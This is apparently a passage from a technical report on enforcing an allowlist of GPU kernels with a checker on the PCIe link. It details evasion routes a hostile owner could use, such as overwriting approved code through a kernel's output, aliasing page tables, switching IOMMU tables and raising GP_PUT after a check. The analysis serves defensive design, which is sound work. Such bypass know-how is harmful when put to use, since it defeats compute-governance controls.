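These messages have a more regular format than the pushbuffer. *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes each message as a queue header, a second header with a function number, and then the parameters. A queue element can hold up to 16 memory pages, including its headers, and the driver splits longer messages into several elements. The first element carries the real function number and the rest carry a continuation code, so a checker must join the elements before interpreting the message.

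Gu and colleagues extracted the encodings of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. Most probably don't affect which kernel runs, but someone would have to go through them to find the ones that do.

Page-table updates can take several routes. NVIDIA's driver has a type of channel for small memory operations that write page-table entries, so some updates cross the link as pushbuffer commands. The CPU can also write to tables in GPU memory through a PCIe window. On Volta, the top level of the tables can be in host memory, according to NVIDIA's manual. The CPU could then change that level without sending a packet, and the observer would see the change only when the GPU next read the table.

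Copy commands on privileged channels can use physical addresses, and the owner can create such channels because they control the operating-system kernel. A checker that inspects only virtual addresses could therefore miss a copy that overwrites approved code or the page table.

The doorbell is one of many registers in a window called BAR0, which spans 16 MB on an H100, or 4,194,304 addresses at 4-byte intervals. Gu and colleagues read every address. In the ordinary mode, 7.94% of them (about 333,000) returned a non-zero value, and 80.25% returned an error code. Public documentation explains only a small number of these registers.

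That count probably leaves out some registers that matter to a checker. The A40's doorbell always returned zero when Yan and colleagues read it, so a scan of this kind would not distinguish a write-only register from an empty address. Nobody outside NVIDIA can be confident that the known doorbell is the only register that can start work. The cautious policy would block all writes to BAR0 except those known to be necessary for normal operation. Someone would have to compile that list for each GPU generation.

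### Firmware images at start-up

The GSP manages the GPU's resources. If the owner could replace the GSP's firmware, the link checker's assumptions about how the GPU handles channels and memory might no longer hold.

On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* and Gu and colleagues describe this sequence:

1. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), another small processor on the GPU, boots from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. It is ready before the driver loads.
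2. The driver places two signed images in host memory. GSP-FMC is a first-stage loader, and GSP-RM is the main GSP firmware.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the address of GSP-FMC, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature. The message also gives the address of the GSP's boot arguments.
4. The FSP copies GSP-FMC into the GPU, checks the signature and starts it.
5. GSP-FMC copies GSP-RM into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.

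In NVIDIA's 2026 driver code, the message goes through BAR0, so it crosses the link as writes. The images cross later, as read completions. The host supplies the public key along with the signature, so the FSP presumably also compares the key with a trusted value inside the GPU. Otherwise, anyone could pass the check by signing an image with their own key.

The traffic is different on Ampere, the A40's generation. There, the boot ROM of another on-chip processor, SEC2, starts the chain by verifying a program called the Booter, which loads GSP-RM. The driver also needs to run an image called FWSEC on the GSP. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, this image is stored in a ROM on the card, so the driver has to read it from there first.

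According to Linux kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in starting the GSP on Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's driver that SEC2 can also start it, by a similar process. Until this is settled, a checker would need to recognise both sequences.

The GPU already verifies the firmware image's signature, but a valid signature shows only that NVIDIA approved the image at some point. It does not show that the image is free of known flaws, or that the authority enforcing the allowlist has reviewed it. The owner could try to load an old signed version with a published vulnerability. The GPU may have its own protection against this, but the kernel documentation on the FSP does not describe any. A link checker with a list of approved firmware hashes could block the old version even if the GPU would accept it, and could also hold back a new version until the authority had examined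 it.

Such a list would be short, but it would need regular updates because NVIDIA usually ships GSP firmware with its driver releases. In a patch on the Linux kernel mailing list, the driver inserts a signature into the Booter image before the GPU uses it. The bytes on the link can therefore differ from those in the published file, so the checker would have to allow for the signature field when it hashes the image.

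A link check also misses firmware that is already on the card. The FSP's firmware has started before the driver sends anything, and an observer on the host link would see stored firmware being updated only if the update crossed that link. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, attackers can also reach the GPU through the baseboard management controller, a separate processor for remote server administration.

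An H100 can help close this gap by signing a report on its own state. The report contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and configuration, which a verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA. An interposed processor could request this report before allowing any launches, though it would then rely on the GPU's internal security as well as its own inspection.

The FSP also accepts messages that query or change the GPU's configuration, including its confidential-computing mode and NVLink settings. An 8-bit field in the header distinguishes these messages (0x13) from the start-up message (0x14). A link checker could therefore fairly easily stop the owner from turning on a feature that would bypass the checker. It would have to check the existing settings first, because some persist after a restart.

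### Routes that avoid the host link

GPUs in the same server are often connected directly to each other. On the eight-GPU H100 board that Gu and colleagues used, NVLink connects every GPU to all four NVSwitch chips, which pass traffic between the GPUs. NVIDIA's driver has a channel type for copies between GPUs and can choose the best copy engine for each NVLink connection. The copy command crosses the first GPU's host link, but the data goes straight to the second GPU without crossing the second GPU's host link.

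One GPU without a checker would therefore be enough to supply unapproved code to the other seven. The code must still be launched on the receiving GPU, but the checker there would have only the code's address from the launch descriptor, with no record of what was written to it. If every GPU has a checker, the one on the sending GPU can record both the code's arrival and the copy command that forwards it. The checkers would have to share this information, or each would have to block launches of any code whose arrival it had not recorded itself.

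NVLink may also let a peer GPU change the queue. On the A40, the GPFIFO is in GPU memory. If a GPU on a multi-GPU board also kept its GPFIFO there, and the owner's driver mapped that memory for a peer, the peer could add an entry and advance GP_PUT over NVLink. The host's next doorbell for that channel would look routine, and the GPU would process the extra entry with the expected ones. A checker can detect the extra entry only by reading the queue from GPU memory when the doorbell arrives, instead of relying on the writes that crossed the host link.

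Network cards can also write to GPU memory directly, so data from another server does not have to pass through host memory. If the card and the GPU share a PCIe switch, the switch can send packets from one to the other without involving the CPU. An interposed processor between the CPU and the switch would miss these packets, so it has to sit between the switch and the GPU to receive them as PCIe writes.

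In that second position, the checker can usually tell the card's writes from the CPU's, because each packet includes an identifier for the device that sent it. But a device under the owner's control could give a false identifier, so it is safer to treat a network write like any other and assume that it may contain code, commands or queue entries.

Coherent CPU-GPU links are a harder problem, because they can remove the PCIe connection where the checker would sit. NVLink-C2C, which joins the CPU and GPU in NVIDIA's Grace systems, lets each processor access the other's memory directly while the hardware keeps their caches consistent. The GPU's memory appears as a range of addresses in the CPU's memory map. The driver can still use a pushbuffer, a GPFIFO and a doorbell, but its commands may reach the GPU without crossing PCIe. The operating system may still list the GPU as a PCIe device, but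 that is weak evidence about the physical path.

The packet types in the table would then no longer apply. A checker would have to handle NVIDIA's own protocol, on a connection built into the board or module, with no slot for another device. Caching would also make individual memory accesses harder to follow, because a processor can cache a line of the other's memory and read it repeatedly without causing new traffic, and several writes can cross as a single transfer.

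Retrofitting a checker onto the host link is therefore most plausible for GPUs that connect to their CPU over ordinary PCIe, such as the A40 in Yan and colleagues' server. On Grace systems, the checker would probably have to be built into the CPU, the GPU or the link between them, which would require NVIDIA's cooperation.

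## What must the checker decode and remember to know which kernel is being launched?

The doorbell write contains a channel identifier and nothing about the kernel. To get from that identifier to an entry on the allowlist, the checker must follow a chain of addresses through the queue, the commands and the launch descriptor. It can interpret most of these addresses only with information that crossed the link earlier, sometimes hours before the launch.

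### From the doorbell to the allowlist

The table shows the steps on an NVIDIA GPU, assuming the buffer placement that Yan and colleagues found on their A40.

| Step | What the checker needs | Where it gets this |
|---|---|---|
| Doorbell value to channel | A table of live channels | Messages to the GSP, or direct writes to memory, at channel creation |
| Channel to new GPFIFO entries | The GPFIFO's address and size, the old GP_PUT and the new one | Channel creation, then writes to USERD |
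| GPFIFO entry to pushbuffer segment | The entry's 8 bytes and the page table for reading queues | Writes to the GPFIFO and page-table updates |
| Segment to commands | The segment's contents | Its own read of host memory |
| Commands to launch descriptor | Register values that earlier commands set | Earlier pushbuffer segments |
| Descriptor to code address | The descriptor's contents and the layout for its version | Data embedded in the pushbuffer, or a separate transfer |
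| Code address to physical memory | The page table for the compute engine | Page-table updates |
| Physical memory to code bytes | A record of the last data written there | The code upload |
| Code bytes to allowlist entry | A hash of the code and the current list | Its own calculation, and the authority that approves kernels |

AMD's launch packets remove steps from the middle of this chain, but the checker still needs a table of queues. According to ROCm, AMD's driver registers each queue with the GPU's command processor, so the checker could build its table from those registrations.

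A checker could most easily make a silent mistake in address translation. NVIDIA's *GPU INSTANCE RAM (RAMIN)*, in the Volta manual, describes the instance block, 4 KiB of memory that hold a channel's state. One field gives the page table for the queue-reading hardware and the copy engines. The compute engine takes its page table from a separate array, which has room for 64 tables, one per subcontext. The same virtual address can therefore refer to two different places in memory.

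The owner could exploit this by uploading approved code to an address through a copy engine, then launching a kernel at the same address under a subcontext whose page table maps that address to different memory. A checker that tracks only one page table per channel would allow the launch.

A subcontext can also turn on address translation services (ATS), which make the GPU look up addresses in the CPU's page tables as well as its own. The CPU's tables are in host memory, where the owner can change them without sending a packet. The simplest policy is to refuse any channel that uses ATS.

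### What the checker has to store

The channel table has a row for each live channel. Each row contains the channel's identifier, the address and size of its GPFIFO, the location of USERD, the page tables, and the position up to which the checker has inspected the queue. The checker needs that position because one doorbell write can cover several new entries.

The checker also keeps a copy of the GPU page tables. Mapping an A40's 48 GiB of memory once in 64 KiB pages takes 786,432 entries, or 6 MiB at 8 bytes each. With 4 KiB pages, it takes 96 MiB. A small processor with its own memory could store that much, but the total can be larger because every process has its own tables and the owner can map the same memory many times. The checker must track where the GPU keeps the real tables, since a copy command can overwrite them like any other memory.

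A third structure, the region map, lists the parts of memory that hold approved code. Each entry has a physical address, a length, a hash and the entry points a launch may use. Physical addresses are a better key than virtual ones because the owner can give the same code several virtual addresses, or later point one virtual address at different code.

Finally, the checker needs the current register values for each subchannel, because a GPU register keeps its value until another command changes it. In the source code of Ryujinx, an emulator of the Nintendo Switch and its older NVIDIA GPU, the code that handles a launch command takes the descriptor's address from a register that an earlier command set, then reads the descriptor from GPU memory. That earlier command may have been in a different pushbuffer segment, so the checker has to parse every segment from the channel's creation onwards,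 including those that launch nothing.

According to NVIDIA, the saved state of a channel includes the current command header and a count, which suggests that the GPU can pause partway through a command. The checker has to follow such commands across segments or reject any segment that ends in the middle of one.

### An example from upload to launch

The values in this example are made up but plausible. The kernel's code is 40 KiB long, so the driver sends it through a copy engine. The GPU uses 64 KiB pages.

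1. The driver creates a channel. The checker records its identifier, 0x12, its page tables, and a GPFIFO of 1,024 entries at virtual address 0x200300000.
2. A page-table update maps virtual address 0x7f2000100000 to physical address 0x340000000 in GPU memory. The checker makes the same change in its copy.
3. A copy command gives 0x7f2000100000 as the destination for 40,960 bytes. The GPU fetches the code from host memory with at least ten read requests. The checker puts the completions in order, hashes the result and finds the hash on the allowlist. It then marks physical addresses 0x340000000 to 0x340009fff as approved code, with one entry point at the start.
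4. Some time later, the driver writes a GPFIFO entry at 0x200300030, raises GP_PUT from 6 to 7 and writes 0x12 to the doorbell. The checker holds the doorbell write. The new entry points to a segment of 84 words at 0x202610000.
5. The checker translates that address, reads the 336 bytes from host memory and parses them. One group of commands writes an embedded 256-byte launch descriptor to 0x202700400. The next command puts 0x2027004 in the register for the descriptor's address, which leaves out the last two hexadecimal digits because they are always zero. Another command triggers the launch.
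6. The descriptor gives the code address as 0x7f2000100000 and the grid as 128 blocks of 256 threads. It also gives the address of the argument buffer.
7. The checker translates the code address with the compute engine's page table and gets 0x340000000. This is the entry point of an approved region, so the checker forwards the doorbell write.

If the descriptor had given 0x7f2000100040 instead, the launch would still have run approved code but skipped the first 64 bytes, which might contain a check that the kernel's safety depends on. The checker therefore has to compare the exact entry point as well as the region.

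A kernel may also call functions outside its own region. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) handles this by hashing each kernel together with every function it can reach. It computes the hash once per kernel and reuses it for later launches. The system records the execution path of a CPU program and its GPU kernels so that a separate verifier can tell if an attacker has diverted either.

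WarpGuard's prototype uses FNV-1a, a fast, non-cryptographic 64-bit hash. This is a reasonable shortcut in a prototype where the operating system and driver are trusted. But a hostile owner could search for a malicious kernel with the same hash as an approved one, so a link checker would need a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256.

### When an approval stops being valid

A training run launches the same kernels repeatedly, so the checker should hash each one once and cache the approval. It must drop the approval when the facts it was based on change.

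Any write to an approved region ends its approval, even if it changes only one instruction. The write may come from the CPU through a PCIe window, from a copy command, from data embedded in the pushbuffer or from a network card. The checker has to compare the destination of each write with its region map. When a copy engine moves data within GPU memory, the data does not cross the link but the command usually does, so the checker can still end the approval of any region the copy overwrites. If the command copies an entire approved region, the checker can mark the destination as approved once the copy has finished.

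Remapping a virtual address does not change the code in physical memory, but the next launch at that address may fetch code from a different physical location. Because GPUs cache recent translations, the GPU may keep using the old mapping after a page-table update until the driver tells it to discard the cached one. Until then, the checker cannot tell which mapping the GPU will use, so it should hold back launches at that address unless both mappings lead to approved code.

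When the driver destroys a channel, the checker should delete the channel's row and register values. Otherwise, the checker would inspect the wrong queue if a new channel got the same identifier. The checker can keep its approvals for code after the channel is gone, because they are tied to the memory.

After a GPU reset, the checker has to discard all its recorded state. If the checker itself restarts, it loses that state while the GPU still holds channels, mappings and code set up earlier. Unless the checker can recover trustworthy records, the safe course is to reset the GPU before allowing another launch.

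### Code that changes after the upload

The hash covers the bytes that crossed the link during the upload. A running kernel can write to GPU memory without sending a packet over the link, so the hash may no longer match what that memory holds later.

Lindenmeier and colleagues point out that NVIDIA GPU memory has no execute-permission bit, which separates code from data on a CPU. The GPU can run code from any memory that a program can write to, so an approved kernel can write unapproved code that the GPU can then run.

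A kernel that adds two lists of 2,000 integers, each 4 bytes long, will copy one list to the output address if the other is all zeros. The owner can fill the list being copied with machine code and give an approved region as the output address. The kernel then writes 8,000 bytes there, enough for 500 instructions at the 16 bytes each that NVIDIA has used since Volta. On the link, this looks like two lists of data and one approved launch. The next launch from that region runs the owner's code, while the checker's map still shows the original hash.

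Write protection on the GPU would block this route only if the owner could not bypass it through the page tables. Lindenmeier and colleagues recommend that future GPUs enforce a rule that CPUs already support, under which memory can be writable or executable but never both. They argue that this would make it impossible to inject code into a GPU, but they assume that the operating system and the driver can be trusted. A link checker has to work without that assumption. A page-table entry can already make a page read-only, but an owner who controls the page tables can map the same physical memory at a second, writable address.

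For an allowlist, the GPU would have to protect physical memory in a way the owner cannot undo. For instance, signed GPU firmware could lock a region after the upload and block code anywhere else from running. The hash from the upload would then stay valid until the firmware unlocked the region, and the checker would only need to track when that happened. NVIDIA would have to change the GPU or at least its firmware to support this.

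The checker could instead read the code back from GPU memory before each launch. This would reveal earlier changes, but a kernel already running could still alter the code afterward.

Another approach is to check the code from inside the GPU. *SAGE* (2022) describes a program that runs on an untrusted GPU and computes a checksum over its own code. A trusted verifier on the CPU sends it a series of challenges and times the answers. The design aims to make any change to the program either slow it measurably or produce a wrong checksum. Once the program passes, it checks the integrity of the user's kernel, prepares the GPU and runs the kernel. This check happens much closer to execution than a hash at upload, but it depends on precise timing and on a program tuned closely to the GPU's hardware. An interposed processor could take the verifier's place, provided the owner could not imitate the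 expected response time with a faster or modified GPU.

### Do the arguments need checking too?

The list-adding example shows that they do, at least on current NVIDIA GPUs. The owner made an approved kernel write code by changing only the output address and the input data.

Arguments can also divert a kernel without changing its code. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a matrix-vector kernel that copies values into a fixed-size array on each thread's stack. An argument, n, determines how many values it copies. If n is too large, the values run past the end of the array and overwrite the function's return address. The researchers reproduced a published attack of this type on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. The overflow made the kernel run a function that a normal run never called, which added 10 to a buffer instead of 1. Because the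 code was unmodified, its hash would still have matched.

The launch size also matters. In the matrix-vector kernel, the number of threads per block affects how many times each thread runs a loop and which memory it accesses. WarpGuard's design lists the permitted kernels and launch sizes for each place in the CPU program that launches work. The prototype only records the launches, and a person has to compare them with the list. A link checker cannot reliably tell which line of the CPU program made a launch, so it would have to store the permitted sizes in the kernel's allowlist entry.

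The entry could also specify which arguments are output addresses and how to calculate the size of the output. The checker could then refuse any launch that would write over code, queues or page tables. This works for kernels whose addresses are all in the argument buffer. Some matrix libraries instead pass the address of an array in GPU memory that holds the final addresses, and an earlier kernel may have filled in that array. The final addresses may therefore never cross the link, so only protection on the GPU can limit where such a kernel writes.

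The authority that approves kernels can remove some of this burden. It could require kernels to check their own bounds. It should also reject any kernel that works as an interpreter, because the owner could give it a forbidden program as data. But unless the GPU protects code from being overwritten, even a well-written matrix multiplication kernel needs limits on its output address.

### Formats that change and code that loaders alter

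NVIDIA's published headers leave many commands unexplained. In *Introducing NVK*, Collabora, which works on the open-source NVK driver, welcomes the headers because they name the registers, but calls them a poor substitute for documentation. Driver developers can manage with the headers because they only need to send commands they understand, but a checker has to handle whatever a hostile owner sends. It should therefore reject unknown commands by default, which will sometimes break legitimate software.

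Mesa documents a command that calls a macro, a small program that runs in the GPU's command-processing hardware and can issue further commands. Ekstrand (2025) reports in *Nouveau/NVK Update* that Mesa's driver also uses macros for compute work on later Ampere GPUs. A macro might therefore launch a kernel without a launch command in the pushbuffer. The checker would have to simulate each macro or allow only macros with approved hashes and known effects.

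Every new GPU generation adds work. Ekstrand, who leads development of the driver, says Blackwell completely changed the layout of the launch descriptor and added new options to the copy engine. NVIDIA released the headers after a delay, and the developers had trouble getting hardware. One had a Blackwell GPU in March 2025, Ekstrand had one in May, and a third contributor never got one. Their driver still passed the conformance tests for the Vulkan graphics standard by August, so a small team can adapt to a new format within months.

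Data-centre GPUs are harder for outsiders to support. Ekstrand's *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* (2025) explains that the driver should in theory mostly work on Hopper, the H100's generation, but the developers could not test it because most of them had no Hopper hardware. A link checker's developer would need the hardware and headers for a new GPU before the first customers installed it. Otherwise, the checker would have to block the GPU or let it run unchecked.

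The allowlist is less stable than a list of file hashes because some machine code is produced only when a program loads or runs. CUDA programs contain kernels as machine code for particular GPUs, as an intermediate code called PTX, or as both. The driver translates PTX into machine code at load time, and the result can vary with the GPU and the driver version. Frameworks such as PyTorch can also generate new kernels while a program is running. Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that their precomputed records cannot cover such kernels, and leave the problem to future work. For a link checker, developers could compile everything in advance with fixed settings, or a trusted compiler could sign each new kernel it produces. The second option would preserve more of the convenience of current frameworks, but the checker's security would then depend on the compiler.

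Even precompiled code may change when the loader places it in memory. Lindenmeier and colleagues note that some NVIDIA call instructions contain absolute addresses. The loader has to fill these in once it knows where the called function will be, so the uploaded bytes can differ from the file and from one run to the next. A checker that compares plain hashes would then reject legitimate code. A developer could measure how often this happens by comparing the files with captured uploads for each CUDA version.

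WarpGuard's hash probably avoids the problem, since Lindenmeier and colleagues define it over the position and operation code of each instruction. But elsewhere they write that it covers all instruction bytes, which would include the addresses. If the hash covers only the operation code, an attacker could change a constant or a call target without affecting the hash. A safer method is to list in the allowlist entry exactly which fields the loader may change. The checker would zero those fields before hashing, then check that each address leads to an approved function.

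### Ways to make the task smaller

Much of the difficulty comes from accepting any traffic that a GPU could execute. An authority could instead require software to use the GPU in a more limited way, and have the checker block all other traffic.

A cooperating driver could declare where it puts code, page tables and queues, so the checker would not have to search for code among ordinary data. The checker could compare these declarations with the traffic and block a launch if the two disagreed, so it would not have to trust them. It would still have to watch for writes that the driver had not declared.

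The driver could also keep the layout fixed by creating all its channels at start-up, putting every pushbuffer in one range of host memory and leaving the page tables unchanged during a job. The checker could then reject any GPFIFO entry that pointed outside that range and any later change to the tables. PyTorch already keeps freed GPU memory for reuse, so a fixed layout seems possible for many training jobs. It would be awkward on machines that many users share.

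Linux already contains a small working example of restricted commands. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/vc4 Broadcom VC4 Graphics Driver* describes the driver for the GPU in the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. This GPU has direct access to system memory, and no hardware limits which parts it can reach. A malicious program could use it to overwrite the operating system, so the driver inspects what programs submit:

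- For lists of drawing commands, the driver accepts only known types of command and makes sure that every address is within the program's own buffers. It writes the checked version to a separate copy, which the GPU reads.
- For shaders, which are small programs that run on the GPU, it inspects the code once, when the program creates the buffer. Nothing can change the buffer afterwards, because the driver does not let programs map it into their memory, export it or draw to it.
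- For the lists that load and store parts of the image, the driver writes the commands itself. Checking a program's version was hard to get right and took a lot of CPU time, while the number of valid configurations was fairly low.

The last of these choices would suit kernel launches too. The checker could accept a short request with an approved kernel's number, a grid size and a list of arguments, and build the launch descriptor itself instead of parsing one from the owner. It would then need to write only one valid format, which is much easier than recognising every dangerous one. Unlike a link checker, however, the Raspberry Pi driver runs in a trusted operating-system kernel and can make a shader's memory immutable.

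Petrie and Aarne propose something similar at a higher level, where developers could reach the accelerator only through a framework with a limited set of functions. Developers could also declare all of a job's operations in advance, instead of one by one as the job runs. This would let the checker examine the whole job before it starts, but it does not suit models that choose their next operation based on the data. Petrie and Aarne give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs through different parts of the network.

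The most restrictive option is to replay recorded commands. *Safe and Practical GPU Computation in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2023) describes GR-T, which does this on mobile GPUs. GR-T is designed to run neural networks inside TrustZone, a protected area of Arm processors, without putting the large and often vulnerable GPU driver there. It first runs a job with the full driver and records the register accesses and memory contents that pass between CPU and GPU. A much simpler program in the protected area then replays the recording with new input data. This works because the recorded interactions do not depend on the input values.

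A recording works only on the GPU model that produced it, and smartphones use about 80 GPU models. Park and Lin therefore split the recording between two machines. A cloud server without a GPU runs the driver and forwards each register access over the internet to the GPU in the user's device. Recognising a handwritten digit takes about 2,800 of these accesses, so the researchers grouped and predicted them, which cut the recording time from hundreds of seconds to tens of seconds. The server signs the recording. The device checks the signature before playback, isolates the GPU during playback, and resets the GPU before and after. On a development board with a Mali G71 GPU, playback took 25% less time than running the same jobs normally.

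To get consistent recordings, Park and Lin limited the driver's job queue to one job, so that the CPU and GPU never used the shared memory at the same time. They also had to find the commands, code and page tables in a memory layout that the manufacturer keeps secret. Mali page tables have execute-permission bits, which helped to locate the code, but this clue is not available on NVIDIA GPUs.

With this method, a link checker would allowlist recordings instead of kernels. The checker would itself send the recorded commands to the GPU and accept only input data from the owner. It would not need to parse command streams during the job, and the signed recording would include the code, arguments and launch sizes. The input data could still exploit a flaw in a kernel, so the kernels in approved recordings would have to handle any input safely.

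Training looks like a reasonable candidate for recording, since it repeats nearly the same step thousands of times. A chatbot service is a worse one because its input length keeps changing, so it would need a recording for each permitted size. GR-T also gives no evidence about servers with several large GPUs, where jobs overlap and the GPUs exchange data. Limiting the queue to one job could waste a lot of those GPUs' capacity.

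### Can the interlock treat the accelerator as a black box?

Petrie and Aarne's black-box claim is wrong for a checker that identifies kernels in ordinary CUDA traffic. Such a checker must know the layout of channels, commands, descriptors and page tables, and when the GPU discards an old address translation. It must also trust that no undocumented register or command can start work another way. Petrie and Aarne partly concede this when they discuss declared operations, warning that hidden or untrusted state inside the accelerator would make checking difficult.

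Restricted formats and replay reduce what the checker has to interpret during a job, but somebody still has to understand the GPU well enough to approve a recording or write the descriptor. The scheme also relies on the GPU to start from a clean state after a reset, execute the commands it receives and ignore commands from elsewhere. This trust is easier to manage because experts can examine a fixed set of recordings before deployment and the checker can stay simple.

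Petrie and Aarne propose sampled recomputation for the network card. This is closer to a black-box check because it requires no knowledge of NVIDIA's commands, but it cannot block a launch.

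## How can a launch be blocked or rewritten without a gap between check and use?

Identifying the kernel is only useful if the GPU then executes the commands that the checker inspected. The check-to-use gap is the interval between checking data and the GPU's using it, during which the data could change. With the 336-byte pushbuffer segment from the earlier example, the owner could exploit the gap as follows:

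1. The program writes a segment that launches an approved kernel, then rings the doorbell.
2. The checker holds the doorbell write, reads the segment from host memory and finds the kernel on the allowlist.
3. The checker forwards the doorbell write.
4. A second CPU core overwrites the 4-byte word that gives the launch descriptor's address.
5. The GPU fetches the altered segment and launches a different kernel.

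The fourth step does not need precise timing, because the GPU fetches the segment only when the channel's turn comes, and the owner can keep the engine busy with another channel until then. NVIDIA's Volta manual defines the length of a turn as a timeout times a power of two, in units of 1,024 nanoseconds. With the listed values of 128 and 2³, a turn lasts about 1.05 milliseconds, while a CPU core can overwrite a word in well under a microsecond.

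The owner may be able to defeat the check without changing the segment. Most servers have an I/O memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the addresses in DMA requests and can use a different table for each device. The operating-system kernel controls these tables, so the owner could make the checker and the GPU receive different data when they read the same address. Even if the checker used the GPU's identifier for its reads, the owner could switch tables between the checker's read and the GPU's.

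Other structures in host memory have the same problem if the GPU reads them after the check. Examples are the GPFIFO entries in Nouveau's layout and the top level of a page table.

### Can a channel pick up new work without another doorbell write?

At least on Volta, a GPU can pick up new work without another doorbell write. According to NVIDIA, a driver may write to GP_PUT to start more work in a channel. When the GPU loads a channel's saved state, it may begin with the saved GP_PUT and switch to the newer value in USERD shortly after. A channel that is switched out before finishing its work will therefore pick up the new GP_PUT the next time it runs. The owner could submit a long approved job, wait for the checker to forward the doorbell write, and then add an unapproved entry and raise GP_PUT while the job is running.

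So the checker has to control GP_PUT as well as the doorbell. If USERD is in GPU memory, the host's write to GP_PUT crosses the link and the checker can hold it. But Volta also allows USERD in host memory, where the host can change GP_PUT without sending a packet. The checker would then have to intercept the GPU's read of USERD and return the last GP_PUT value it approved.

NVIDIA notes that writing to the doorbell has the same effect as writing to a field called FORCE_PENDING, except that user-mode drivers can access the doorbell. An owner who has modified the kernel-mode driver could use either one, so the checker has to control both.

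### Four places to enforce the decision

The checker can delay the doorbell, change the data that the GPU reads, give the GPU a protected copy of the commands, or stop either the channel or the whole device. The storage listed in the table excludes what the checker needs to identify the kernel.

| Method | Extra storage | What the program experiences on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the doorbell | One bit per channel, or 512 bytes for Volta's 4,096 channel identifiers | It waits for a completion signal that never comes |
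| Hold or alter returned data | From one unfinished command up to a whole segment, which can be almost 8 MiB | A hang, a GPU error or missing results, depending on what the checker returns |
| Copy the commands | Each segment until the GPU has finished with it: 336 KiB for 1,024 segments of 336 bytes | An error code if the driver supports one, otherwise a hang |
| Stop the channel or device | Almost none | The channel stops partway through its work, or every program on the GPU loses its state |

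The simplest method is to delay the doorbell, which Yan and colleagues did in software with their shadow page. The checker needs to store only one bit per channel, because a doorbell write only marks a channel as having work and repeated writes can be merged. To refuse a launch, the checker can drop the write or substitute the identifier of a channel that does not exist, which the GPU ignores. This stops a launch on an idle channel, but it does not prevent changes to the buffer after the doorbell has gone through, or new work on a channel that is already running.

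Changing the returned data closes the gap for everything the GPU fetches from host memory, because the checker passes on the same bytes that it inspected. It can forward each command after checking it, without holding the whole segment, and hold the launch command until it has identified the kernel. To cancel the launch, it can overwrite each word of that command with 0x20000000, a header with a count of zero, which the GPU treats as a command that does nothing. But a command's data can be in a different segment from its header, and the GPU would read 0x20000000 as data in that position, so the checker must know exactly where each command begins.

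The checker also has to handle the semaphore release that normally follows the launch. If it leaves the release in place, the program continues as though the kernel had run, and uses whatever was already in the output buffer. If it removes the release, the program hangs. It could return a PCIe error instead, but the driver would probably respond by resetting the channel or the GPU.

This method misses anything that the GPU reads from its own memory. The checker also has to work out which reads fetch commands from the queue entries and page tables, since on the link these reads look like any other read of host memory.

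To use a protected copy, the checker reads the segment once into memory that the host cannot write, checks the copy, and makes the GPU fetch its commands from there. To redirect the fetch, the checker can change the address in the GPFIFO entry and map its own memory into the GPU page table. Because the GPU's reads pass through the checker, it could also leave the address unchanged and answer the read from its copy. Later changes to the original segment then have no effect, and neither do different IOMMU tables.

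The copy protects only the data it contains, so if the launch descriptor or the arguments are elsewhere in host memory, the checker has to copy them too. It also has to detect when it can reuse the space. NVIDIA recommends tracking a channel's progress with semaphores because the values the GPU writes back to USERD can be out of date, so the checker could add its own semaphore release to each segment.

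Stopping the channel is mainly a fallback for a violation that the checker detects too late. On Volta, the checker could submit a new runlist that leaves out the offending channel, and block the driver from putting it back. A short unapproved kernel may finish before the new runlist takes effect. The switch also ends the current turn of every channel on the old runlist, so other programs would be interrupted briefly. Resetting the GPU is more thorough but more disruptive, because losing one GPU in a training run across many usually stops the job until it can restart from a checkpoint.

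### What PCIe allows a checker to delay

PCIe normally keeps writes in order. If the CPU writes a GPFIFO entry, then GP_PUT, then the doorbell, the checker receives them in that order, so it has the new entry before the doorbell arrives. This ordering does not cover the CPU's writes to host memory, which never cross the link.

The ordering rules normally prevent later writes, and completions travelling in the same direction, from overtaking an earlier write. If the checker holds a doorbell write and keeps every packet behind it in order, data that the GPU has requested for other jobs has to wait too. To avoid this delay, the checker has to set the doorbell write aside and let unrelated packets pass, while still holding any that would change the queue it is inspecting.

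A simple design could also deadlock. While the checker holds the doorbell write, it reads the pushbuffer from host memory, and the completion comes back behind any writes the host sent earlier. If held writes have filled the checker's buffers, it cannot accept the writes ahead of the completion. The check then waits for data that cannot arrive until the check finishes. The checker therefore needs enough buffer space to keep accepting writes during its own reads.

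Time limits apply to reads but not to writes. A device must receive the data it requests within a set time, which is between 50 microseconds and 50 milliseconds by default, though software can set a longer limit on some devices. If the checker holds the completion, the reply that carries the data, for too long, the GPU reports an error. A local check that takes a few microseconds should fit within the limit, but there may not be time to ask a remote server for a decision.

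Holding a write can still cause a timeout indirectly, because a read must not overtake an earlier write. Nouveau reads a value back from USERD before it rings the doorbell. If the checker is holding the GP_PUT write at that point, the CPU core waits for the read to return while the CPU's own time limit runs. The checker could avoid this by answering the read itself from its stored copy of USERD.

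Packet boundaries may not match command boundaries. The host may split the reply to a read at 64-byte boundaries, so the 336-byte segment could arrive in six completions. A five-word command that starts at byte 56 would then have its header and first value in one packet and its other three values in the next. Replies to different read requests can also arrive out of order. The checker has to put the packets back in order and carry unfinished commands from one packet to the next, or it could parse a value as a header.

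### What existing command parsers do

Operating systems have inspected GPU commands for years, usually to stop one program from reading or overwriting another's memory. *Glider* (Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach, 2014) explains that a driver can make up for missing memory protection in the GPU by checking every command before the GPU receives it. These parsers do not compare kernels with an allowlist, but their designers have had to deal with the same gap between check and use.

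The best-documented example is Intel's i915 driver for Linux. Some generations of Intel GPU ignore register-access commands in batches (buffers of commands) from ordinary programs, but certain OpenGL features need those commands. The driver therefore parses these batches itself. If a batch is safe, the driver submits it with a privileged setting that turns off the hardware's check.

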